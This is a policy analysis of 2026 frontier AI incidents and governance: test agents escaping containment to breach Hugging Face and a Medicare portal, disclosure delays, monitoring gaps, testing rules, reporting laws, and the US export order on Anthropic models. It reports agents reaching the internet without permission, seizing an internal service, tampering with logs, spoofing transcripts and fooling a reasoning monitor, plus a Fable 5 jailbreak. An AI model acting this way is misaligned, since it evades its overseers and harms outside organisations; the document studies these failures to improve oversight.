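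On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own tests. In that case the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

### When each company told others

| Incident | Company learned | Told the victim | Told a government | Told the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July | Alert on 19 July, link to Hugging Face found on 20 July | 20 July | No date in OpenAI's main account; Hugging Face had told law enforcement by 16 July | 21 July |
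| Anthropic's first three incidents, from April | 23–24 July | 27 July, though one organisation had not yet responded | No date in Anthropic's report | 30 July |
| Anthropic's fourth incident, January | August | Date not stated | Date not stated | After 31 August |
| OpenAI and an Australian Medicare portal | August | 10 September | 10 September | By October |

Hugging Face discovered the attack itself. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI found that its own agents might be involved.

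OpenAI and Anthropic acted within days of recognising what had happened to private companies, but recognising it took much longer. Anthropic did not notice its April incident for about three months, or its January incident for about seven. The two organisations it had managed to contact by 30 July had also not noticed.

The Medicare case is harder to excuse. Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme, so the victim was the government. OpenAI learned of the incident in August but took at least ten days, and perhaps as long as 40, to notify officials. It is also unclear what Anthropic told any government about its own incidents. In a letter of 2 September, congressman Greg Casar complained that the company had not answered his question about this, and asked for the logs, which it had not released (Casar, 2026).

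### The warnings before July

OpenAI did not need outside approval to run the ExploitGym test, and nobody outside the company could order it to stop the test. Its own staff saw signs of trouble well before the attack. In late May a team noticed an agent using the message board and reaching the internet when it should not have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

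A second alert came on 5 July, after the agents' activity disabled an internal service. This time responders found that agents had taken control of the service. They repaired it, and testing resumed on 7 July, although the leaders handling the incident still did not understand that agents were communicating with one another. The next day agents had internet access again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the technical report as an admission that the company missed some of these signs and failed to act on others.

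The *New York Times* reported on 29 September that employees had raised concerns about the monitoring of tests before the incidents. The companies' own accounts support those concerns. OpenAI used software to monitor the written reasoning of models in many training runs and most internal coding work, but not in these tests. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Anthropic had strengthened its internal security in the spring, but it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after the tests. It concedes that tests run by outside partners were the biggest gap. Both companies had stronger protections on the models they sold than on the less restricted ones they were testing.

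Monitoring a model's reasoning would not be enough alone. Anthropic found that one of its newer monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. In the OpenAI case, noze reports that 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed. Investigators therefore also need network traffic records stored where the agents cannot access them.

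### Pauses and new rules for testing

Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. It soon restarted internal tests with new monitoring. Outside tests of unreleased models stayed on hold until partners could meet new conditions, and had resumed by 31 August. The company also paused riskier training exercises for several weeks.

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and by 25 July had stopped all training and use of the research model. It then paused reinforcement learning, a type of training, on models intended for release. These pauses were expensive but temporary. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that its largest planned training run restarted on 28 August. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that on 20 September an agent in another training run got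 past its internet restrictions and queried an outside chatbot, and that OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models.

Anthropic's conditions for outside testers are the clearest published standard for this work. They apply to every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards:

1. Run the test in a sealed environment without internet access by default, and verify the settings each time before starting.
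2. First have the model look for ways out of the environment, under close human supervision.
3. Confirm that each task has a solution.
4. State in the prompt which targets and actions are allowed. Write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access".
5. Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic as the test runs, and end it if the model goes outside the permitted scope.

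The third and fourth rules take little effort and address what went wrong, since OpenAI's agents had impossible tasks and Anthropic's models received false information. Following the second rule is itself a dangerous-capability test, so Anthropic recommends doing it inside a second sealed environment. The first rule has a drawback for research, because a model cut off from the internet may behave differently from one attacking a real company. Anthropic allows exceptions if it and the tester can reliably detect and halt a run that goes out of scope.

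OpenAI has gone further for training. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) states that the responsible approach is to train the most advanced models without live internet access. The company has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out. But its Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, under a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so no outside body has to agree before a test starts.

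Anthropic's agreement with METR gives outsiders more access after the fact. Investigators have at least eight weeks, can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and can interview employees, who are free to share confidential information. These terms are much better than a non-disclosure agreement with a company veto. But Anthropic granted them voluntarily, and another developer could refuse.

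### Rules on reporting incidents

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovery. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour limit but does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

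It is doubtful whether the California law covered the Hugging Face attack. Loss of control of a model counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to get round monitoring also counts, but only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage). The law excludes deception in a test designed to elicit it. OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with their logs in a test of hacking rather than deception, so a lawyer could argue either way.

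European rules fit these cases better. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The voluntary code of practice gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, counted from when they learn that their model was involved, and two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A five-day rule in Australia would have required OpenAI to report the Medicare incident by 5 September. It is less clear how the European duty applies to an internal model that no customer can use. A sample safety policy by METR (2025) draws on the EU code and the California law, so a developer could handle both sets of duties in one procedure.

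A different definition of an incident would catch problems earlier. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers set out a "national security case" before releasing a system, and treat anything that weakens a claim in it as an incident. Developers would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours. If OpenAI had claimed in such a case that its test agents could not reach the internet, it would have had to report what the team saw in late May, before anyone outside the company was harmed. The proposal would need to cover internal models as well as public ones, and the agency would have to handle many minor reports.

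In Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. The bill would require large developers to be able to shut down their models, to report certain incidents, and to preserve the model's weights and activity records for investigators. Investigators may need these to rerun the model and learn why it behaved as it did, as Anthropic's researchers did with the model that had apparently stopped by itself.

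A duty to report incidents only works for incidents that someone has noticed. When Anthropic (2026) proposed in June that governments require developers to disclose incidents on an ongoing basis, it had not yet discovered its own incidents from January and April.

### Hazard levels for AI

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026) proposes that the US government set hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards that each level requires. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Energy Department's laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would draw up both within six months. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would test them against real incidents. The framework is modelled on the biosafety levels of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Energy Department's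 categories for nuclear facilities.

There are four biosafety levels. At level 1, students can work on an open bench with microbes not known to make healthy adults ill. Level 4 is for viruses such as Ebola, which staff handle in sealed cabinets or while wearing suits with their own air supply. The level depends on the experiment as well as the microbe, since a procedure that sprays droplets into the air may need stricter precautions. AI levels should likewise depend on how the model is used as well as on the model itself. A model answering customers' questions behind several safeguards is less dangerous than the same model in a hacking test with the safeguards off, and a single level for the model would hide that difference.

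The nuclear categories depend on how far harm could spread if a facility's material escaped, without assuming that its safety systems work. For AI, this would mean classifying a model by what it can do without refusals and filters. Nuclear inspectors can calculate a category from the type and amount of material on site, but a model's abilities become clear only through testing. Testers would therefore need strong containment before they knew which level applied. A sensible rule would be to treat a new model as at least as dangerous as the most capable existing one until it has been tested.

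Unlike a virus, an AI model can also look for weaknesses in its containment. A building that contained Ebola safely last year will probably do so this year if staff maintain it, but each new AI model may be able to escape a test environment that contained the previous one. An AI hazard level would therefore have to require repeated breakout tests with the newest models, as well as a list of equipment.

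The framework would also place independent examiners inside AI companies, as regulators do at large banks and nuclear plants. An examiner at OpenAI could have questioned the 27 June decision to let the test continue, and one with the power to stop the test might have prevented the attack. Official testers also make mistakes, as the British institute's incident showed, so examiners would need to inspect government tests as well as private ones.

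The framework would penalise companies that hide known risks. On its own, that penalty could discourage companies from looking for risks, because a developer that reviews few transcripts will know of few risks. The safeguards required at each level should therefore include monitoring every test and keeping records that examiners can read directly.

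## The US executive order and export order of June 2026

The United States has an official but voluntary process for examining powerful AI models before release. President Donald Trump created it on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, which covers models with advanced hacking abilities and rules out compulsory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone. The export order lasted 18 days, but it changed what other companies could expect if they refused to cooperate.

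The executive order was a response to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, an early draft would have made government vetting mandatory, and a later one gave the government 90 days with each model. Trump postponed a signing planned for 21 May because he did not want to impede the American lead over China, as Biometric Update's *Trump’s frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered* reports. The final version is voluntary and gives the government 30 days. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) describes the shorter period as a compromise between officials worried about national security and those opposed to regulation.

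### Section 3 of the executive order

The review process is in section 3 of the order, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to do the following, in consultation with the White House and NIST:

- **Clause (a): the benchmark.** The agencies develop a classified way of testing models' hacking abilities, and set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether each model meets it, after consulting other officials. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".
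- **Clause (b)(i): designation.** Developers can ask the government whether a model they are still working on is covered.
- **Clause (b)(ii): early access.** Developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners. The government must protect the model's confidentiality, its security and the developer's intellectual property, and guard against misuse by its own insiders.
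- **Clause (b)(iii): trusted partners.** The developer and the government work together to choose which organisations get the model early, with the aim of making critical infrastructure more secure.
- **Clause (c): no licensing.** Nothing in the section authorises a compulsory licence, preclearance or permit for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of new AI models.

Under the order's text, the 30 days run up to the model's release to trusted partners, though Breaking Defense (2026) describes them as a period before publication. The public might get the model weeks after the partners do, so a company that takes part could wait much longer than a month to sell its model widely. The government has at most a month with the model before the partners get it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that this may be too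 short to identify the risks, and that the process will have gaps if major developers decline to take part.

Breaking Defense also points out that developers can't opt out of the NSA's benchmarking. The NSA has to run it whether or not they cooperate, but section 3 gives the agency no power to demand an unreleased model. If a developer refused to share one, the NSA would probably have to wait for the public release and test that version with its safeguards on.

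The order sets no criteria for choosing trusted partners, although early access could be valuable to a security company or a bank. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, told The Register that the government's role could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in dispute with the administration. Anthropic was already in such a dispute. The Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the two sides were still in court in November 2026.

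Clause (c) also protects developers less than it seems to. It limits only section 3, and section 5 preserves agencies' powers under other laws, including export laws. Section 5 also states that the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer who believed the voluntary process had become compulsory could not sue under clause (c) alone.

### The Treasury's clearinghouse

Section 2 of the order gave the Treasury 30 days to set up an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators that choose to join. The clearinghouse coordinates their search for software flaws, confirms that reported flaws are real, decides which are most urgent and helps distribute patches. By then, Project Glasswing's partners had found so many flaws that maintainers needed help deciding which to fix first.

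In 2024, O'Brien proposed a body that would receive reports about what AI models can do. The Treasury's clearinghouse deals with flaws in ordinary software, so a company that discovered its model was unusually good at breaking ciphers would have no obvious reason to report it there. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury did not specifically request money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. The Service also warns that collecting sensitive details about models and cyber threats in federal systems could attract attackers.

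Section 2 also directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Biometric Update questions whether these organisations have the staff to use them safely. A small hospital would probably benefit more from patches that install automatically.

### The unpublished framework

The agencies had until 1 August to complete the voluntary framework described in clause (b). Hess (2026) wrote on 29 July, in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, that it was nearly ready, but that it was still unclear how the review would work, which models it would cover and whether it was truly voluntary. The administration reportedly finished the framework at about the deadline, but it was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models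 remains hidden* (2026), and on 13 October, according to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*.

Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the large developers have read the review framework, that developers of open-source models were mostly left out of the preview, and that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wants the framework published. A large company can therefore plan a release around the review, while a start-up has to guess how long it will take and what the government will ask for. According to the Congressional Research Service, the questions could cover a model's architecture, training data and safety tests, which a small company might need months to document.

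Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts that classifying the benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. That is a good reason to classify the benchmark, but it doesn't apply to the rest of the framework, such as whom to contact, how long each step takes and how the government will protect the weights. Publishing these details would help developers without telling an attacker much.

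The administration has been more open about a separate voluntary accord on companies' internal controls. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the administration met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic on 3 December and then announced their commitments. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards in place, and a board committee is to aim to meet by then to review compliance.

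### The export order, 12 to 30 June

Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company to obtain a licence before exporting either model to any country or transferring it to a foreigner anywhere, including inside the United States, according to the text quoted by News Times (2026). Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented one of Anthropic's customers, wrote in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. Bloomberg reported that the letter also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

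Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He gave no technical evidence. The concern arose from a jailbreak of Fable 5, the public model, and the two sides describe it very differently. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, sets out both accounts:

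- **The administration's account** comes from David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser. He said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak that made Fable usable as a cyberweapon. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused.
- **Anthropic's account** is that the jailbreak was narrow and revealed a few minor flaws that were already known. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too.

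Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) adds that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws. Security teams make the same request every day, but attackers can also use the answer, so the two accounts could describe the same demonstration. The important question is how much more Fable could do than its competitors once someone had bypassed its safeguards, and neither side has published a comparison that would answer it.

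Anthropic could not reliably distinguish foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for all customers within hours. Its other models stayed available. The next day the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run, and promoted it as free of borders, according to Lawfare.

On 26 June Lutnick partly reversed the order. A second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, let Anthropic provide Mythos 5, without a licence, to organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic described the approved users as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not change the restrictions on Fable 5, and Lutnick reserved the right to alter the list of approved organisations at any time.

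Lutnick withdrew the rest of the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to three conditions: it would look for security risks and deal with them before being asked, work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity to the government. Lutnick wrote that the department could bring the restrictions back if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

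The conditions would not have stopped the jailbreak that caused the dispute. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it had said that narrow jailbreaks were likely, and it was already monitoring for them. Axios reported that it was unclear how the company had addressed the government's original concerns. The agreement on future models was probably the most lasting change, because it gave officials a role in later releases.

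### The deemed-export rule and the two legal grounds

The order affected people inside the United States because the deemed-export rule treats showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague as an export to that person's home country. Permanent residents do not count as foreign. Whether the employer needs a licence normally depends on the technology and the colleague's nationality. But Lutnick's letter applied to every nationality, so Anthropic needed the same licence for a Canadian as for a Russian.

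Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a notice telling a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that precedes a new regulation. Commerce had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the June letter:

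1. **Emerging technology.** Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
2. **Military intelligence.** Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the department require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

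The military intelligence rule concerns particular countries, so it is an odd basis for restricting exports to Britain or Canada. The emerging technology provision has no such limit, but four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote that the statute requires consultation between agencies and public notice. In their letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked whether the department had followed this procedure and, if not, why it thought it could skip it. If they read the law correctly, the department could act overnight only under the military intelligence rule, which supported a much narrower order than the one it issued.

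It is also doubtful whether an AI model counts as "technology", which the statute defines as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item. Lutnick's letter did not identify one. The Biden administration had tried to control model weights in January 2025, under a rule that the Trump administration chose not to enforce. Controlling the weights would be the most natural use of export law, because a company can send them abroad like any other file. But Anthropic's customers never receive the weights, so a control on weights alone would have affected only the company's foreign staff.

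### Why remote access was not an export before

In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had said that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no source code or controlled technology. Under these opinions, a company could let foreign customers use a program on its American servers without asking anyone's nationality. Mayer Brown notes that the cloud computing industry has relied heavily on the opinions and that they were still on the department's website when the letter went out.

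The House also seems to have thought that the department lacked this power. In January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the department regulate remote access to controlled items. The bill would be largely unnecessary if existing law already covered such access. Mayer Brown treats the bill as evidence that existing law does not, though courts do not always read much into a bill that has not become law.

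The department's best argument is that sending working attack code to a user abroad could be an export, even though the model stayed in the United States. Rozenshtein thinks such code could itself be "technology", since it may be information necessary for using cyberattack tools. But this argument justifies blocking dangerous answers, which Fable's safeguards were already intended to do. To defend a ban on all foreign use, the government would have to show that the safeguards were too weak to rely on, which Anthropic disputed.

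A more orderly alternative to the letter was to publish a control in 0Y521, a temporary category of the department's export list. Mayer Brown suggests the department could do this once it knows which technical features worry it. Every developer could then read the same definition. This would have taken longer than one evening, but the control could have replaced the letter within a few weeks.

### A foreign researcher on three dates

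Suppose a software security researcher from India works in the United States on a temporary visa and wants to use both models to look for flaws in hospital software. The table shows what Anthropic could lawfully provide her without a licence, depending on where she worked.

| Employer | 11 June | 13 June | 27 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | Both models | Neither | Mythos 5 |
| **A company on the approved list** | Fable 5, and Mythos 5 if the company was already a partner | Neither | Mythos 5 |
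| **A university not on the list** | Fable 5 | Neither | Neither |

Her nationality made no difference on 11 June, but on 13 June Anthropic would have needed a licence to let her use either model, even if she worked for Anthropic and had helped build the model. Rozenshtein warned that such a rule could exclude some of the people needed to fix the problem that worried the government. An American colleague could legally have used Fable 5 that day, but Anthropic had switched it off for everyone. Both could still use older Claude models, other companies' models and GLM-5.2, which they could run on the university's computers.

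By 27 June, a researcher's access to the models depended more on her employer than on her nationality. If her employer was on the government's list of approved organisations, she could use Mythos 5 but not Fable 5, which had stronger safeguards. This makes some sense, because the government had approved the organisations using Mythos but knew nothing about most users of Fable. However, a university researcher could not use even Fable, the safer model. The exemption for fundamental research did not help her, because it covers results that researchers are free to publish, not a company's proprietary model.

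The next such order could instead exclude only foreign users, if companies can tell which users are foreign. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises companies to consider whether they need internal controls based on users' nationality. Since October, Anthropic has also asked individual applicants to its Cyber Verification Program for a government photo ID. Fewer American customers would complain about an order that excluded only foreigners, so officials might find it easier to issue one.

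### No interagency review and no court ruling

When a company applies for an export licence, the State, Defense and Energy Departments normally review the application alongside Commerce. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that no such review had taken place before the June letter and that none was necessary, according to S&P Global (2026). He declined to confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the jailbreak with the White House. He said the decision was based on the government's evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a part of NIST that tests models, was responsible for such assessments.

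A review by other departments might have caught some of the problems. The Pentagon could have described how losing Mythos 5 would affect the companies that defend its networks, and the State Department could have predicted how allies would react. Neither department would have needed weeks to do this. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the administration increasingly made major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of public rules that apply to everyone.

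The only reported lawsuit against the letter ended before a court could examine it. Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. According to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*, Legion had built its product around Fable 5, and some of its developers were Canadians working in Canada. Legion argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act and asked the court to set it aside. Anthropic was not a party to the case.

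*Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that Legion had dropped its claims after the government lifted the controls. No judge has therefore decided whether an AI model is technology under export law or whether using one remotely is an export. This could easily happen again, because a company that receives a letter has strong reasons to negotiate, and an order that lasts less than three weeks will usually end before a court can rule on it.

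### Whether the framework has become licensing

In June, the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warned that the voluntary steps in the executive order "could harden into de facto compliance expectations". Critics think this has already happened. The fullest case is *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research organisation. Adam Conner wrote both this article and the October piece on the unpublished framework.

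Conner bases his argument on the order of events. The administration disclaimed licensing on 2 June and imposed a licence on Anthropic on 12 June. On 26 June OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had given the government. It had planned an open launch, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news" and attributed it to a government request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release. Conner concludes that the government now decides in practice when companies may release models and who gets them first. OpenAI formally agreed to wait, but it did so shortly after the government had imposed the licence on Anthropic, its competitor.

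The administration's defenders can cite the text of the order, which no agency has tried to change. OpenAI said it regarded the limited launch as a short-term step while it worked with the government on a repeatable process. The controls on Anthropic ended once the company made fairly modest commitments. GPT-5.6 and the two Anthropic models are only a few cases, all from before the framework was finished, so they may reflect improvisation more than settled policy.

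Kessler's testimony weakens this defence. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the executive order. He was describing a penalty for refusing to take part, which makes taking part a requirement rather than an invitation. Conner's term therefore seems fair for a large company that keeps its model on its own servers. It fits smaller developers less well, because their models may never attract official attention.

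The strongest evidence of whether the framework is voluntary would be what happened to a company that declined the review and released a covered model anyway. If nothing happened to it, the framework would be voluntary. No such case is publicly known, and outsiders might not recognise one, because whether a model is covered depends on a classified benchmark.

### Speed and leverage against secrecy and arbitrariness

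The June letter showed that the government can act within hours. If a jailbreak had turned a public model into a cyberweapon, waiting for a new regulation would have been reckless. Even Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued for such a power days before the letter. The letter also gave officials leverage that the executive order had not, and they used it to obtain commitments on future models.

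Export law is a poor substitute for the power Amodei had in mind. It can restrict foreigners' use of a model, but a dangerous model is just as dangerous when an American criminal uses it. The June order affected Americans only because Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign. The secrecy also made it impossible to judge whether Anthropic had received equal treatment. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities, and Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, publicly welcomed the action against a company his department was fighting in court. These facts raise the suspicion that officials were punishing Anthropic but do not prove it. A published standard would have made that suspicion much easier to test.

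The reformers' proposals have much in common. Amodei wants the government to base its actions on third-party assessments, with protection against favouritism. Conner wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to compulsory disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override vote. An article in War on the Rocks argues that the voluntary approach has failed and that the United States needs the kind of standing review body the executive order avoided creating.

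A short time limit would preserve most of the advantage of speed. For example, the government could restrict a model for 14 days on its own authority, but would then have to persuade a judge with access to the classified evidence to keep the restriction in place. Anthropic would have had a hearing by 26 June, the day it negotiated a partial exemption. Judges know little about hacking and tend to defer to officials on national security, but they would at least require the government to write down its reasons.

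Opponents of any such power can object that unpredictable interruptions push customers towards Chinese models, which are cheaper and nearly as good. War on the Rocks makes this point about the June order, and the release of GLM-5.2 one day after the shutdown supports it. A clear law would reduce the uncertainty but not remove it, since an official in Washington could still switch off the product.

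### British testers and other allies

The June export order cut off America's allies as well as its adversaries, and the allies had no say in it. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch" and cited it as a reason for the EU to develop its own AI. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British security institute RUSI, describes the executive order and the export order as parts of one shift, in which decisions about who may use advanced AI move from open politics into national security.

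The effect on safety testing may matter more than the effect on customers. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic let the US government and the UK AI Security Institute test the model's safeguards. The June letter covered any foreign person anywhere, so as written, Anthropic would have needed a licence to let the UK institute examine the disputed jailbreak. The institute has tested more advanced models than almost any other body, and its opinion could have helped settle the dispute.

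US officials have also reportedly asked AI companies to keep new models from British testers until a US review is complete. This is a reasonable request because each additional group with access to an unreleased model could leak it, and an American agency may want to find out first whether a model can attack American networks. The British institute's own tests had also led to unauthorised actions on the live internet in the summer.

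If American agencies take the full 30 days and the company then releases the model to its partners, the British testers will first see it when other organisations are already using it. They could still report problems, but too late for the company to fix them before release. Two institutes working separately are also likely to find different flaws. It would be better if both tested at the same time, with the British agreeing to share findings with Washington first. Conner lists as an open question whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments at all. While the framework stays secret, a British official cannot tell whether a delay comes from a written rule or from a request that a company is free to refuse.

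### Staying below a classified threshold

A covered frontier model is one that scores above a threshold that most researchers are not allowed to know. Hickok expects participating companies to learn their own models' scores, but notes that some of the people who build a model may not find out if they lack a clearance. The executive order requires no unclassified summary for Congress or the public. Small companies, academics and journalists therefore can't check where the threshold lies or whether the NSA applies it consistently.

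The order imposes no penalty on a researcher whose model crosses the threshold, but a university would still have good reasons to stay below it. Designation could draw the attention of export officials, and a letter like the one Anthropic received would stop the university's foreign students from working on their own project, when many laboratories could not continue without them.

Imagine a university group that trains an open-weight model to find flaws in medical devices. The group can't run the NSA's tests, so it has three options:

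- **Ask the government.** Clause (b)(i) allows this, but the group may have to hand over an unfinished model. If the answer is yes, the reasons may be classified, and the group would not know which abilities to remove.
- **Leave a wide margin.** The group could stop well short of anything that might qualify. It would then abandon some useful defensive work that was never near the threshold.
- **Carry on and publish.** Because published technology falls outside the export rules, the group would escape the deemed-export problem by posting the weights online, where nobody could recall them.

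The last option is the worst for security and may be the most attractive to a cautious university lawyer. A published threshold would make it less tempting, because a group that knew it was well below the threshold would have no need to hurry.

The NSA could guide researchers without revealing its tests by naming several public benchmarks and stating that any model scoring below a given level on them is presumed not to be covered. The list would need frequent revision because public tests quickly become too easy, as GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench suggests. A developer could also train a model to score badly on purpose, but most academic groups have no reason to do so, and the NSA could still designate a model trained this way.

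Researchers who disagree with a designation also need someone to appeal to. An advisory committee like the one in the 1981 scheme for cryptography papers could tell a university group whether the NSA had applied its threshold correctly, even if the committee could not explain the details. The executive order does not provide for such a committee, and the NSA both sets the threshold and decides who has crossed it.

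## Theft and spying by staff at Google and OpenAI

Access rules for customers do little good if employees can steal a company's secrets. Two American criminal cases involve staff of leading AI companies. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of stealing trade secrets. Abdulrahman Alfozan, a former OpenAI engineer, has pleaded not guilty to secretly recording conversations at the company and is awaiting trial. There is no public evidence that either man took a model's weights.

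### Linwei Ding

Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on technology for its AI supercomputers. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential information from Google's network to a personal account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics chips, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. They could have saved a competitor a good deal of work on the data centre needed to train a model, but they would not have let anyone run one of Google's.

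While still at Google, Ding discussed a senior job with one Chinese start-up and founded another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

Google took more than 19 months to discover the main copying. According to the indictment of March 2024, the company noticed a separate upload in early December 2023. Ding told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted any Google information he had. He resigned on 26 December. Fortune's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms* (2024) reports that Google learned three days later that he had presented as chief executive of one of the Chinese companies at an investor conference in Beijing. Google then searched the history of his network activity, which it had held all along but apparently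 never examined, and found the earlier uploads.

The jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires proof that the thief knew or intended that a foreign government would benefit. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) and later reports. His order, quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, held that there was insufficient evidence that Ding had this knowledge or intention when he took the files. Ding applied to a Chinese government talent programme, and wrote that he planned to help China match the world's best computing infrastructure, but the timing probably hurt the prosecution because he applied in late 2023, months after the uploads in question.

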